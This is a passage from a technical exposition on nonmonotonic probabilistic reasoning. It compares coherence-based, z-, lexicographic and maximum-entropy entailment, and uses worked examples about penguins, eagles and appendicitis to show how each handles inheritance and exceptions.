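| Swallow, flies, has legs | 1 | 0 |
| Penguin, flies, no legs | 0 | 0.03 |
| Penguin, flightless, no legs | 0 | 0.97 |

Questions about birds use the first distribution, in which all birds fly and have legs. Penguins have probability zero there, so questions about them use the second distribution, in which 3% of penguins fly. All three premises hold, and none of them makes penguins impossible.

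This treatment has an odd consequence for betting. Someone who gives "flies" a probability of 1 for birds must be willing to pay 1 for a ticket that can never pay more than 1. If Tweety turns out to be a flightless penguin, they lose the whole stake. Coherence permits this bet, even though it can lose money and cannot make any, because coherence rules out only a *certain* loss.

### Coherence-based entailment

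Premises usually give intervals rather than exact prices. They are coherent if we can choose a price from each interval so that the prices are coherent together. Coherent premises entail (ψ|φ)[l,u] if every price for ψ given φ that is coherent with some such choice lies between l and u. Papers in this tradition call this g-coherent entailment, where "g" stands for "generalized". Gilio, Coletti and Scozzafava developed much of the theory in the 1990s, and Coletti and Scozzafava's book on it, *Probabilistic Logic in a Coherent Setting*, appeared in 2002.

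Biazzo and colleagues proved that this kind of entailment is ordinary logical entailment from fewer premises. To answer a question about φ:

1. Suppose that φ has probability zero.
2. Remove every premise whose condition can still have positive probability while all the remaining premises hold.
3. Repeat step 2 with the premises that are left, until there is nothing more to remove.
4. Drop the supposition about φ, and find the tight interval that the surviving premises logically entail.

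For a question about penguins, we first suppose that penguins have probability zero. Birds can still have positive probability, since they can all be swallows that fly and have legs. We therefore drop both premises about birds. We keep the premise about penguins because its condition has probability zero. The interval for flying is [0, 0.05], as it should be, and the interval for having legs is [0, 1].

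To answer a question about birds, we suppose that there are no birds. Then there are no penguins either, so every premise stays. We conclude that birds certainly fly, certainly have legs and are certainly not penguins.

The procedure removes the premises about birds because they can hold in the first distribution while penguins have probability zero there. The removed premises then put no limits on what happens in a later distribution. This happens even without the conflict about flying. If the only premise is that birds have legs with probability 1, the intervals for penguins and for red birds are both still [0, 1]. Coherence-based entailment therefore lacks both inheritance properties, L-INH and P-INH.

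A probability of 1 is therefore weaker under coherence than a strict rule. Under logical entailment, (legs|bird)[1,1] means the same as "all birds have legs", but under coherence it allows legless birds as long as they have probability zero among birds. Excluding them altogether requires the strict rule bird⊃legs. This rule removes the worlds with legless birds, so penguins then have legs under coherence too.

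Another way to restore inheritance is to require that the subclass make up a minimum share of the wider class. Suppose that at least 95% of birds have legs and at least 10% of birds are penguins. If penguins have probability zero, birds must too, so the procedure removes nothing. The probability that a penguin has legs then lies in the interval [0.5, 1], the same as under logical entailment. If instead 100% of birds have legs, all penguins do too. So coherence-based entailment differs from logical entailment only where the premises allow the class in question to have probability zero within wider classes.

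Coherence is a stricter test of consistency than satisfiability, but it supports fewer conclusions. Every coherent set of premises is satisfiable. A set is coherent if one distribution satisfies all its premises and gives every condition a positive probability, but the penguin premises are coherent without such a distribution.

### The match with System P

These weak conclusions are familiar from default reasoning. Biazzo and colleagues proved that if all the premises have the interval [1,1], they entail (ψ|φ)[1,1] under coherence exactly when System P derives φ ⇒ ψ from the corresponding defaults.

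The rule of Cautious Monotonicity shows why they match. Suppose that B and C both have probability 1 given A. By the multiplication rule,

Pr(B∧¬C|A) = Pr(¬C|A∧B)·Pr(B|A).

The left side is 0 because C is certain given A. Since Pr(B|A) is 1, Pr(¬C|A∧B) must be 0, so C is certain given A∧B. This argument would fail if Pr(B|A) could be 0, as it could for red birds, because the premises don't imply that birds are ever red.

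Adams interpreted defaults as probabilities that we can bring as close to 1 as we like. Other accounts used infinitely small probabilities, or distributions in which each world is more probable than all the less probable worlds combined. The coherence approach instead uses ordinary numbers and a probability of exactly 1, but it must allow exceptional classes to have probability zero.

There is also a test for these conclusions that involves no probabilities at all. It combines several defaults into one conditional bet, their *quasi-conjunction*. The bet goes ahead if the condition of at least one default is true, and wins if the world violates none of them. A conclusion follows if some set of the defaults has a quasi-conjunction with two properties:

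- Whenever the combined bet wins, a bet on the conclusion wins too.
- Whenever a bet on the conclusion loses, the combined bet loses too.

The defaults that birds fly and that penguins do not can be combined into one bet, which goes ahead for any bird and wins only for a flying bird that is not a penguin. A bet that a bird is not a penguin also wins in all these cases. It loses only for penguins, and any penguin violates one of the two defaults. It follows that birds are normally not penguins. It does not follow that *red* birds fly, because a flying yellow bird wins the bet that birds fly but leads only to a refund on the bet that red birds fly. The idea goes back to Adams, and *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence* (2013) examines its role in coherence-based logic.

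### Inheriting certainties only

Coherence-based entailment avoids the empty interval by allowing no inheritance. In *Weak Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Logics*, Lukasiewicz (2002) looked for systems between coherence-based and logical entailment. In these systems, subclasses inherit certainties, as they do under logical entailment, unless those certainties conflict with more specific information.

He called these systems "weak" and those of the previous section "strong". Both groups contain a version of z-entailment and a version of lexicographic entailment, which rank premises, rank interpretations and count violations in the same way. The differences are:

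| | Weak versions | Strong versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An interpretation verifies (ψ\|φ)[l,u] if it satisfies it and | Pr(φ) > 0 | Pr(φ) = 1 |
| For a question about φ, the best interpretations are chosen from those with | Pr(φ) > 0 | Pr(φ) = 1 |
| Subclasses inherit | certainties | certainties and other probabilities |

In both groups, every premise outside the list of strict rules can give way.

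In the penguin example, some interpretation satisfies all the premises and gives birds a positive probability, so the two premises about birds get rank 0. No interpretation does the same for penguins, so (fly|penguin)[0,0.05] gets rank 1. For a question about penguins, we consider only interpretations in which penguins have positive probability. None of these satisfies both premises about flying, so we keep the higher-ranked one, (fly|penguin)[0,0.05].

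Weak z-entailment then discards every premise at rank 0, so the interval for the probability that penguins have legs is [0, 1]. Weak lexicographic entailment discards only the premise that birds fly, and entails that penguins certainly have legs.

The weak and strong versions agree on these questions, but they differ when the knowledge to be inherited is less than certain. If at least 95% of birds fly, then eagles fly with probability at least 0.95 under the strong versions, whereas the weak versions give [0, 1], as logical entailment does. Similarly, the yellow penguin is easy to see with probability at least 0.95 under strong lexicographic entailment, but the weak version gives [0, 1].

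The weak versions make it safer to round a high probability up to 1. Under logical entailment, rounding "at least 95% of birds fly" up to 100% makes flightless birds impossible. Under weak lexicographic entailment, eagles inherit the rounded figure, and we can still ask about penguins as an exception. But it also follows that birds as a whole fly with probability 1, which is false as a proportion, so the rounded premise makes sense only as a default.

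Rounding can also lose a conclusion. Suppose we keep (legs|bird)[1,1] but change the premise about flight to "at least 95% of birds fly". All the premises can then hold together, with penguins as a small part of the bird population, and penguins inherit legs with certainty even under weak z-entailment. If we round the 95% up to 100%, there is a conflict, and weak z-entailment no longer determines whether penguins have legs.

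### The order of strength

For any coherent set of premises, whatever follows under coherence also follows under weak z-entailment. Whatever follows under weak z-entailment follows under weak lexicographic entailment, and whatever follows there follows logically. Lukasiewicz compared the four on an example about ostriches, which has the same structure as the penguin example and gives the same intervals:

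| Question | Coherence | Weak z | Weak lexicographic | Logical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do birds fly? | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Do red birds fly? | [0, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| Do penguins have legs? | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [1, 1] | empty |
| Do penguins fly? | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.05] | empty |

Coherence and weak z-entailment give different answers about red birds. Weak z-entailment and weak lexicographic entailment differ on penguins' legs, and weak lexicographic and logical entailment differ on both questions about penguins. Logical entailment counts as the strongest of the four because an empty interval means that *every* interval follows, so its greater strength is no advantage here.

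The proof of the first step uses rankings of interpretations. Lukasiewicz calls a ranking admissible if it respects the strict rules and, for every premise, some interpretation that verifies the premise ranks as more normal than every interpretation in which the premise's condition has positive probability but the premise is false. Coherence-based entailment accepts only what holds under every admissible ranking. Weak z-entailment relies on just one of these rankings, so it accepts at least as much. (System P and System Z differ in the same way.)

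The second step holds because the best interpretations by the lexicographic count are always among the best by rank. The third step has two cases. If some interpretation satisfies all the premises and gives φ a positive probability, the lexicographically best interpretations are exactly the ones used in logical entailment. If there is no such interpretation, everything about φ follows logically.

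The first of these cases is also the condition under which weak z-entailment, weak lexicographic entailment and logical entailment agree, for the same reason as in the agreement theorem for the strong versions. The two weak systems therefore differ from logical entailment only where it gives an empty interval. Coherence can differ from all three even under this condition. If eagles are birds and birds fly with probability 1, the other three conclude that eagles certainly fly, but coherence gives [0, 1].

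All four kinds of entailment satisfy versions of the System P rules for conditional constraints. Three of them also satisfy Rational Monotonicity and ignore irrelevant facts, but coherence-based entailment does neither, as the examples of the eagles and the red birds show.

The strong versions do not fit into this order. For eagles, when at least 95% of birds fly, strong z-entailment gives [0.95, 1] and logical entailment gives [0, 1]. For penguins in the table, logical entailment implies everything and strong z-entailment does not. Strong z-entailment is also not always stronger than weak z-entailment. When at least 95% of birds fly and all birds have legs, the weak version implies that penguins have legs, but the strong version gives [0, 1] because of the conflict about flying.

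### A dial between the two

In his 2003 report, Lukasiewicz used a parameter λ between 0 and 1, the strength of inheritance, to connect the extremes of passing down no probabilities below 1 and passing them all down unchanged. For a question about φ, we consider only interpretations in which φ has probability at least λ, or positive probability if λ is 0. The same requirement applies when we check which premises conflict for the ranking. Setting λ to 0 gives the weak versions, and setting it to 1 gives the strong ones.

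Suppose that all eagles are birds and that at least 95% of birds fly. Even if all the flightless birds are eagles, at most 0.05/λ of the eagles are flightless. The interval for eagles is therefore

[1 − 0.05/λ, 1],

or [0, 1] if λ is 0.05 or less. This is the earlier bound for a subclass of known share, with λ in place of s. There, the share was a fact about penguins that someone had to supply. Here, we assume it for whichever class we ask about.

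| λ | Eagles fly with probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | [0, 1] |
| 0.2 | [0.75, 1] |
| 0.4 | [0.875, 1] |
| 0.6 | [0.917, 1] |
| 0.8 | [0.938, 1] |
| 1 | [0.95, 1] |

Upper limits are inherited too, but much more slowly as λ rises. An upper limit of u becomes u/λ, capped at 1, as in Gilio and colleagues' formula for a subclass that makes up a known share of its class. In an example from Lukasiewicz's *Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Logics under Variable-Strength Inheritance with Overriding* (2005), yellow things are easy to see with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. At λ = 0.8, yellow birds inherit [0.75, 1], and the upper limit has no effect until λ exceeds 0.9. For a property that exactly half of a class has, neither limit is inherited until λ exceeds 0.5.

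### When exceptions begin to conflict

Increasing λ also makes conflicts more likely. Let birds fly with probability at least 0.95 and ostriches with probability at most 0.05. If ostriches have probability at least λ, flightless ostriches have probability at least 0.95λ. But flightless birds have probability at most 0.05. Both can be true only if

0.95λ ≤ 0.05, that is, λ ≤ 1/19, or about 0.053.

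Up to this point, the premises are compatible and all have rank 0. Above it, the premise about ostriches moves to rank 1 and overrides the one about birds. The 2003 report uses the same premises and also places the change just above 0.05. In the 2005 report, the limits are 0.9 and 0.1, and the conflict begins at 1/9, which agrees with the same calculation (0.9λ ≤ 0.1).

A higher λ can therefore weaken a conclusion. Suppose the premises also include (legs|bird)[1,1]. At λ = 0, ostriches certainly have legs under z-entailment. At λ = 0.2, there is a conflict about flying, so z-entailment drops everything at rank 0 and the interval for legs becomes [0, 1]. Lexicographic entailment gives [1, 1] at every value of λ.

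A medical example in the 2005 report shows the same effect with more premises. Its five rules about patients with abdominal pain are:

| Given | Probability of | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pain on release | rebound tenderness | [0.70, 0.75] |
| high white cell count | rebound tenderness | [0.70, 0.75] |
| rectal pain, pain on release | appendicitis | [0.70, 0.75] |
| rectal pain, rebound tenderness | appendicitis | [0.65, 0.70] |
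| pain on release, rebound tenderness, high white cell count | appendicitis | [0.80, 0.85] |

Judy has a high white cell count and pain on release. At λ = 0, the rules do not restrict her probability of appendicitis. At λ = 0.4, that probability lies in [0.38, 0.93]. At λ = 1, her probability of rebound tenderness is between 0.70 and 0.75. If she has rebound tenderness, her probability of appendicitis is between 0.80 and 0.85. The lower limit for her overall probability of appendicitis is therefore 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The upper limit is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 = 0.895, since every patient without rebound tenderness might have appendicitis.

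If Judy also has rectal pain, the interval at λ = 0.8 is [0.66, 0.92] under both z-entailment and lexicographic entailment. At λ = 1, the last two rules conflict because both now apply to Judy whenever she has rebound tenderness. Lexicographic entailment drops only the fourth rule and gives [0.70, 0.75], while z-entailment drops the first four and gives [0, 1].

### What could justify a value of λ?

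Lukasiewicz's algorithms take λ as an input, along with the premises and the question, so someone has to choose it. Depending on the choice, the answer for eagles ranges from [0, 1] to [0.95, 1].

Taken literally, λ is a claim about how common the class is. This claim is rarely believable. Eagles, for example, are nowhere near 20% of all animals, or even of all birds. The claim also can't be true of every class we might ask about, because at λ = 0.2, at most five non-overlapping classes could each be large enough. If we know the share of a class, we can state it as a premise instead of using λ.

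λ is hard to interpret as our confidence that the particular animal in front of us is an eagle, because the question is how likely the animal is to fly *if* it is an eagle. A witness who is 80% sure she saw an eagle and one who is completely sure have no reason to disagree about that probability, yet λ = 0.8 and λ = 1 give different intervals.

It is more promising to interpret λ as a limit on how unusual a subclass can be. In the eagle example, the premise allows up to 5% of birds to be flightless, and the limit for eagles is 1/λ times that. At λ = 0.2, up to 25% of eagles can be flightless. At λ = 1, the limit is 5%, the same as for birds. One could test this kind of limit on subclasses whose figures are known, and choose λ based on how much they usually differ from the wider class.

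We can get a guarantee even without such data by extending the earlier argument that, for at least 90% of birds, most members of the bird's species have legs. If at most 5% of birds are flightless, the species in which more than 0.05/λ of the members are flightless together contain less than a fraction λ of all birds. So if we pick a bird at random and say that the proportion of its species that can fly lies in [1 − 0.05/λ, 1], we are right with probability greater than 1 − λ.

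| λ | Interval for the bird's species | Probability that it is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | [0.5, 1] | more than 0.9 |
| 0.2 | [0.75, 1] | more than 0.8 |
| 0.5 | [0.9, 1] | more than 0.5 |
| 1 | [0.95, 1] | more than 0 |

On this reading, λ is the risk of error we accept in return for a narrower interval. Someone who can tolerate being wrong about one bird in five can set λ to 0.2. Full inheritance gives almost no guarantee about the risk of error. For instance, 99% of birds could belong to species in which slightly more than 5% of members are flightless, if the remaining species have no flightless members.

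The guarantee covers one inherited limit at a time and assumes the bird is chosen at random. But people often ask about a species because it is odd, and for penguins the interval would be wrong at any λ above about 0.05.

Another difficulty is that λ bounds a class's share of the whole population, not its share of the next wider class. Suppose we add the premise that birds make up at most half of all animals. If eagles make up at least λ of all animals, they now make up at least 2λ of all birds, and the lower limit on the probability that an eagle flies becomes 1 − 0.025/λ. At λ = 0.2, the limit rises from 0.75 to 0.875, although the new premise is not about eagles or flight.

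At λ = 0.5, the lower limit reaches 0.95. If λ is any higher, eagles alone would have to make up more than half of the population, which contradicts the new premise. Both default systems then drop that premise, because it has the lowest rank, and the limit falls back to about 0.9. So increasing λ can widen the interval even under lexicographic entailment. Applying λ to the subclass's share of the class it inherits from could avoid this, but a class can inherit from several wider classes, and each would need its own assumption.

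## Maximum entropy and random worlds

Choosing a value of λ narrows the set of interpretations that count. A rival approach, as old as Nilsson's paper, selects a single probability distribution from those that satisfy the premises. Every question about a possible class then has an exact answer, but the selection is difficult to justify.

### Nilsson's two methods

In the modus ponens example, P and P⊃Q each have probability 0.9, and the tight interval for Q is [0.8, 0.9]. Nilsson suggested two ways of choosing a single probability for Q.

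The first, projection, uses the rows of his matrix V, with an extra row of 1s for a tautology. The row for Q is (1, 0, 1, 0). No weighted sum of the rows for P, P⊃Q and the tautology equals this row. The closest is (1, 0, ½, ½), which is the row for P⊃Q, plus half the row for P, minus half the row for the tautology. Applying the same weights to the probabilities gives 0.9 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.85.

The second method selects the distribution with the highest entropy. The entropy of a distribution that gives the worlds weights p₁, p₂, … is

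H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where a world with weight 0 contributes nothing. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread. With logarithms to base 2, it is 2 when four worlds have equal weight and 0 when one world has all the weight. The premises fix the weights of the two rainy worlds at 0.8 and 0.1, and leave 0.1 to divide between the two dry ones. The first weighting in the rain table gives all of that to one world and has entropy 0.92. An equal division has entropy 1.02, the highest possible, and gives Q probability 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85.

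Nilsson found this distribution with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under constraints. In the solution, each premise has a factor, and the weight of a world is a constant times the factors of the premises that are true in it. Here the constant is 0.00625, the factor for P is 16 and the factor for P⊃Q is 8, so the world where both are true has weight 0.00625 × 16 × 8 = 0.8. Worlds in which the same premises are true therefore get the same weight.

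Both methods give the midpoint of the interval, but this is a coincidence. In Hooker's example with three propositions, the tight interval for C is [0.1, 0.4], with midpoint 0.25, but projection gives 0.32 and maximum entropy gives about 0.28. Projection can even give an impossible probability. If A, A⊃B and B⊃C have probabilities 0, 1 and 0, then C is certainly false, but projection gives it a probability of −0.1. Maximum entropy cannot make this error because it always selects a distribution that satisfies the premises.

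### Penguins again

With conditional constraints, the problem is to maximise H subject to the same linear conditions as before. If any distribution satisfies the premises, exactly one of them has the highest entropy. Suppose the premises are that all penguins are birds and that at least 95% of birds have legs. The solution is:

| World | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Penguin with legs | 0.261 |
| Penguin without legs | 0.014 |
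| Other bird with legs | 0.261 |
| Other bird without legs | 0.014 |
| Other animal with legs | 0.225 |
| Other animal without legs | 0.225 |

The premises do not distinguish penguins from other birds, so entropy is highest when penguins make up half of the birds with legs and half of the birds without. Among birds, having legs is therefore independent of being a penguin. Without the second premise, half of birds would have legs, so maximum entropy raises the proportion only as far as that premise requires, to 0.95. The probability that a penguin has legs is therefore exactly 0.95.

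If we also assume that between 90% and 95% of birds fly and at most 5% of penguins do, then penguins fly with probability exactly 0.05 and still have legs with probability exactly 0.95. Under maximum entropy, penguins make up about 6% of birds, which is rare enough to satisfy all the premises, so no interval becomes empty and no premise has to be dropped.

### Counting worlds

Bacchus and his colleagues reached similar answers from a different starting point, using what they called the random-worlds method. Each world describes a whole population of N individuals, specifying which properties each individual has and which individual each name, such as "Tweety", refers to. The method treats all worlds as equally likely, so the degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of worlds satisfying the premises that also satisfy the statement.

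"80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" can be exactly true only if the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five, so Bacchus and colleagues read it as "within τ of 80%", where τ is a small tolerance. The domain size N is also unknown, except that it is large, so they let N grow without limit and then let the tolerances shrink to zero. If the tolerances shrank to zero first, they would have no effect. The degree of belief is undefined if the limit does not exist.

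The connection with entropy comes from counting worlds. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of 100 birds are yellow, but only about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30. In general, the number of worlds with given proportions of the properties grows roughly as 2 to the power N·H, where N is the size of the population and H is the entropy of those proportions. In a large population, almost all the worlds that fit the premises therefore have proportions close to the highest-entropy ones the premises allow.

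Random worlds thus gives a reason for using maximum entropy that does not depend on information or evenness, but the two methods agree only on properties of single individuals, such as "is a bird". Random worlds also covers relations such as "likes", but Bacchus and his colleagues conjectured that maximum entropy does not apply to them. *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (2013) extends random worlds to premises that are themselves degrees of belief.

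### Default principles as theorems

Bacchus and his colleagues proved that several default principles follow from the method if the limits exist, although they built none into it.

**Direct inference.** Suppose one premise is that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and the only information about Eric in the premises is that he has jaundice. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is then 0.8, regardless of any premises about other classes or other people.

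**Specificity and irrelevance.** Suppose that 90% of penguins, 5% of birds, 30% of animals, 1% of sparrows and nearly all fish swim. Opus is a black penguin with a large nose. Every other class with a known percentage contains either all penguins or none, so the probability that Opus swims is 90%, and his colour and nose make no difference. The theorem requires that the premises mention swimming only in such statistics.

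**Independence.** If two sets of premises share no vocabulary except a person's name, their conclusions about that person are independent. If Eric also belongs to a group of patients of whom 40% are over 60, the degree of belief that he has hepatitis and is over 60 is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* treats blue eyes and jaundice in the same way.

Exceptional classes still inherit unrelated properties, so penguins are warm-blooded if birds are, and yellow penguins are easy to see if yellow things are. The method also handles the gerrymandered class made up of Eric and the jaundiced patients without hepatitis. Hepatitis is rare in this class in almost every world that fits the other premises, so adding its low rate as a premise excludes almost no worlds, and the probability that Eric has hepatitis stays at 0.8.

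Inheritance is not automatic, however. Suppose that 90% of birds chirp, only 20% of moody magpies do, and Tweety is a magpie. Default entailment gives a probability of exactly 0.9 that Tweety chirps, because the premises don't state that she is moody. Random worlds gives a probability below 0.9 because she might be, and the corresponding maximum-entropy calculation gives about 0.83.

When two classes overlap in only one individual, and proportions α and β of them have some property, the degree of belief that this individual has it is

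αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

This is Loui's formula for overlapping classes, written differently. If 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists, the only Republican Quaker is a pacifist with probability 0.69. If both figures were 80%, the probability would be 0.94, because the two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. For Fred, the formula again gives 0.02. Without the assumption about the overlap, maximum entropy gives about 0.05, which is still too low if heart disease is uncommon, because the method treats any rate under one half as evidence against the disease. The obvious remedy is to add the true base rate as a premise.

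### Defaults without numbers

Moisés Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Judea Pearl applied maximum entropy to defaults such as "birds normally fly". As Bacchus and his colleagues describe it, the method requires each default to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, selects the maximum-entropy distribution for each ε, and lets ε shrink to zero. The default A ⇒ B follows if the probability of B given A approaches 1.

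In the penguin example, flightless birds can make up only about ε of all birds, so penguins are about that rare. Flying penguins can make up only about ε of penguins, and so about ε² of birds. Violating "birds fly" therefore reduces a bird's probability by one factor of ε, and violating "penguins do not fly" reduces it by two. A flightless penguin without legs violates both "birds fly" and "birds have legs", each of which contributes one factor, so it is rarer than a flightless penguin with legs by a factor of about ε. Penguins therefore have legs by default.

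Lexicographic entailment agrees here, but maximum entropy adds up the penalties, so several violations with small penalties can outweigh one with a large penalty. Oscar, the penguin with metal wings, violates one default with a penalty of 2 if he flies, and two defaults with a penalty of 1 each if he does not. The totals are equal, so neither conclusion follows, which is the desired result in the ambiguity test.

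Hector Geffner found a case where the penalties that maximum entropy assigns to violated defaults lead to a strange conclusion. Suppose that penguins with jet packs normally fly and that caged animals normally do not. These defaults don't settle whether a caged penguin with a jet pack flies. If we add that penguins normally do not fly, it follows that this penguin flies. The new default makes penguins with jet packs exceptional, which raises the penalty for violating the default about them, although it gives no reason to think that jet packs work in cages. Bacchus and his colleagues trace the problem to using the same ε for every default. With separate tolerances, as in random worlds, no conclusion follows unless we specify which default is stronger.

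Gabriele Kern-Isberner developed the idea behind these penalties into a general theory of conditionals. Its central requirement is that a method should treat two worlds alike if they satisfy and violate the same conditionals. She derived minimum cross-entropy, a version of maximum entropy that can start from any distribution instead of a uniform one, from this requirement and a few other principles. Her models for defaults without numbers, called c-representations, rank each world by adding up the penalties for the defaults it violates.

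### The case from axioms

Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská asked which principles any sensible method of selecting a distribution should obey. In *A note on the inevitability of maximum entropy* (1990), they proved that only maximum entropy obeys all the principles on their list. Three of them are:

- **Renaming.** Relabelling the worlds consistently does not change the answers.
- **Irrelevant information.** Adding premises about entirely separate propositions does not change the answers to the original questions.
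- **Independence.** If the premises give only the probability of U, which is above zero, and the probabilities b of S given U and c of T given U, then S and T are both true with probability bc given U.

Other methods can fail in surprising ways. The centre-of-mass method averages all the distributions that satisfy the premises. If the only premise is that A has probability at least 0.8, and A is the only proposition in the language, the average probability of A is 0.9. Adding a second proposition that no premise mentions lowers it to 0.87. Maximum entropy gives 0.8 in both cases.

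Paris and Vencovská assumed only that the right method selects a distribution, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that it maximises *some* quantity and then worked out which. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2014), Paris recalls that critics accused them of fabricating the principles to get this result, and he denies it. He came to regard maximum entropy as "synonymous with" common sense, at least in this limited setting.

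The theorem is less persuasive to someone who doubts that the premises justify selecting one distribution. Logical entailment obeys the first two principles but violates the third, because it never assumes independence. Defenders of logical entailment can accept the theorem and reply that they were not trying to select a distribution. *Invariant Equivocation* describes objective Bayesianism, the philosophical position that favours selecting one, as still a minority view. Objective Bayesians also disagree about which distribution is the most even-handed, and one recent proposal turns out to be the centre of mass.

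### An exact answer from no information

Lukasiewicz objected in 2001 that maximum entropy does not properly represent imprecise knowledge, since it produces a single distribution even when there are no premises. Without premises, every world has the same weight and every basic proposition has probability 0.5. This removes Nilsson's distinction between the intervals [0.5, 0.5] and [0, 1], because maximum entropy gives 0.5 for both.

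The weights in the penguin table likewise imply that an animal is a bird with probability 0.55 and a penguin with probability 0.27, although neither premise specifies how common birds or penguins are.

A related complaint is that a premise such as "at least 95%" usually leads to exactly 95%, the bottom of the permitted range. Paris replies that with no premises, a coin has probability ½ of landing heads. Someone who believes this also believes that the probability is *at least* ½, and adding a belief they already hold should not change their answer, even though ½ is now at the bottom of the range. He adds that the numbers are degrees of belief and not estimates of a true frequency. This reply works for the coin because the new premise repeats something already believed, but it is less convincing for a survey which finds that at least 95% of birds have legs. Someone who asks how many penguins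 have legs wants an estimate, and the survey gives no reason to prefer 95% to 98%.

Random worlds also has trouble learning from samples. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly and Tweety is a bird outside the sample, the degree of belief that Tweety flies is still ½. The method treats each bird's ability to fly as a separate coin toss, so observing some birds gives no information about the others. Bacchus and his colleagues considered a variant in which birds share an unknown tendency to fly. This variant learns from samples, but too readily. Given that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall.

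### Dependence on vocabulary

Suppose we know nothing about an object's colour. If "red" is the only colour word in the language, maximum entropy gives red probability ½. If the language has "red", "blue" and "green", and each object has exactly one of these colours, red has probability ⅓. The probability falls because the second language divides "not red" into two parts, even though we have learned nothing about the object.

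Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives two further examples. If "colourful" is a basic proposition, it has probability ½. If it means "red or blue or green", and an object can have any combination of the three colours, seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the probability is ⅞. The second example assumes that half of all birds fly. With the basic propositions "bird" and "flies", an animal is a bird with probability ½. With "bird" and "flying bird", an animal can't be a flying bird without being a bird, which leaves three possible combinations. The animal is a bird in two of them, so the probability is ⅔.

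In both languages, though, a bird flies with probability ½. Bacchus and his colleagues suggest that answers may be stable when the premises bear on the question, and that an unstable answer is a sign of insufficient information. This defence works for inheritance when the premise is exact. If exactly 95% of birds have legs, penguins have legs with probability 0.95 however finely we divide penguins or legs. The defence does not fully work when the premise is "at least 95%". Suppose the language distinguishes 39 lengths of leg. Having no legs is then one of 40 possibilities, so without the premise 97.5% of birds would have legs. This already satisfies the premise, so penguins have legs with probability 0.975 instead of 0.95.

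Paris blames missing knowledge, not vocabulary, when maximum entropy gives different answers to the same question. In an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, we can describe how a die lands by its six faces or by 14 possible views of it. A 1 on top corresponds to one of the six faces and also to one of the 14 views, so its probability is 1/6 or 1/14. According to Paris, the second description leaves out the die's symmetry, which critics then use to ridicule the answer. If the same 14 possibilities described an unfamiliar solid with 14 faces, 1/14 would be sensible. Maximum entropy is meant for premises that include *everything* relevant we know, and Paris accepts that this requirement is a serious obstacle to using it in everyday situations.

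This is a good reply for the die, because we know something that favours six equal cases, but we may have no such knowledge to add about the colours. Halpern and Koller illustrate this with two agents who have different sensors, and so different vocabularies, but have not yet observed anything. It would be odd for the agents to disagree about the distance to a tree, and odder still for them to swap opinions when they swapped sensors.

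They also proved that the problem extends beyond maximum entropy. Suppose a method gives "colourful" some definite probability α between 0 and 1 when there are no premises. If vocabulary makes no difference, it must also give α to "red", to "blue" and to "green". But if "colourful" means red, blue or green, and an object has at most one of these colours, then "colourful" has probability 3α, which cannot equal α. More generally, a method whose answers never depend on vocabulary cannot assume by default that unrelated propositions are independent. When every premise is certain, such a method can conclude little beyond what the premises logically entail.

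Halpern and Koller therefore looked for a compromise. Maximum entropy in effect starts from the even distribution and moves to the closest one, in relative entropy, that satisfies the premises. Halpern and Koller instead start from *every* distribution that makes the basic propositions independent, and move each one in the same way. The answers no longer depend on how we describe each separate feature, such as colour, though they still depend on which features we treat as separate. With no premises, the interval for "red" is [0, 1]. With the two premises about penguins, being a penguin and having legs are still independent among birds in every resulting distribution, so the interval for penguins having legs is [0.95, 1], as under default entailment.

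Grünwald, in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, instead interprets maximum entropy as a strategy in a game and distinguishes between different ways of applying the resulting distribution. This avoids the dependence in many cases.

### Intervals, single numbers and networks

The next table compares maximum entropy with logical entailment and with lexicographic entailment, the strongest of the interval-based default systems.

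| Question | Logical | Lexicographic | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No premises: is it red? | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0.5 |
| Do penguins have legs? | [0, 1] | [0.95, 1] | 0.95 |
| Do penguins fly? | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.05] | 0.05 |
| Do magpies chirp? (birds 0.7 to 0.8, magpies at most 0.99) | [0, 0.99] | [0.7, 0.8] | 0.7 |
| Do magpies chirp? (birds 0.9, moody magpies 0.2) | [0, 1] | 0.9 | 0.83 |
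| Does Fred get heart disease? | [0, 1] | [0.09, 0.15] | 0.05 |

In the first four rows, maximum entropy gives a single number within the lexicographic interval. Someone who must set a price or choose a treatment may need such a number, but it doesn't show how much of the answer comes from the premises. In the last two rows, the number lies outside the lexicographic answer, because maximum entropy combines information that default entailment uses separately or treats as a conflict.

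Unlike default entailment, maximum entropy keeps every premise as a statement about the whole population. It therefore needs no rule for dropping premises, but it gives no result when the premises contradict each other outright.

Bayesian networks, like maximum entropy, usually describe a single distribution, but their designers choose the independence assumptions by hand. A network is a diagram in which arrows lead from some propositions to others, with no closed loops. A table for each proposition gives its probability under every combination of truth values of the propositions with arrows leading to it. In a network with arrows from "penguin" to "bird" and from "bird" to "legs", the missing arrow from "penguin" to "legs" means that the two are independent once we know whether the animal is a bird. Penguins then have exactly the same probability of having legs as birds in general. If penguins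 differ from other birds in whether they fly, the designer has to add an arrow from "penguin" to "flies", whereas Grosof's defaults lapse automatically when a premise contradicts them.

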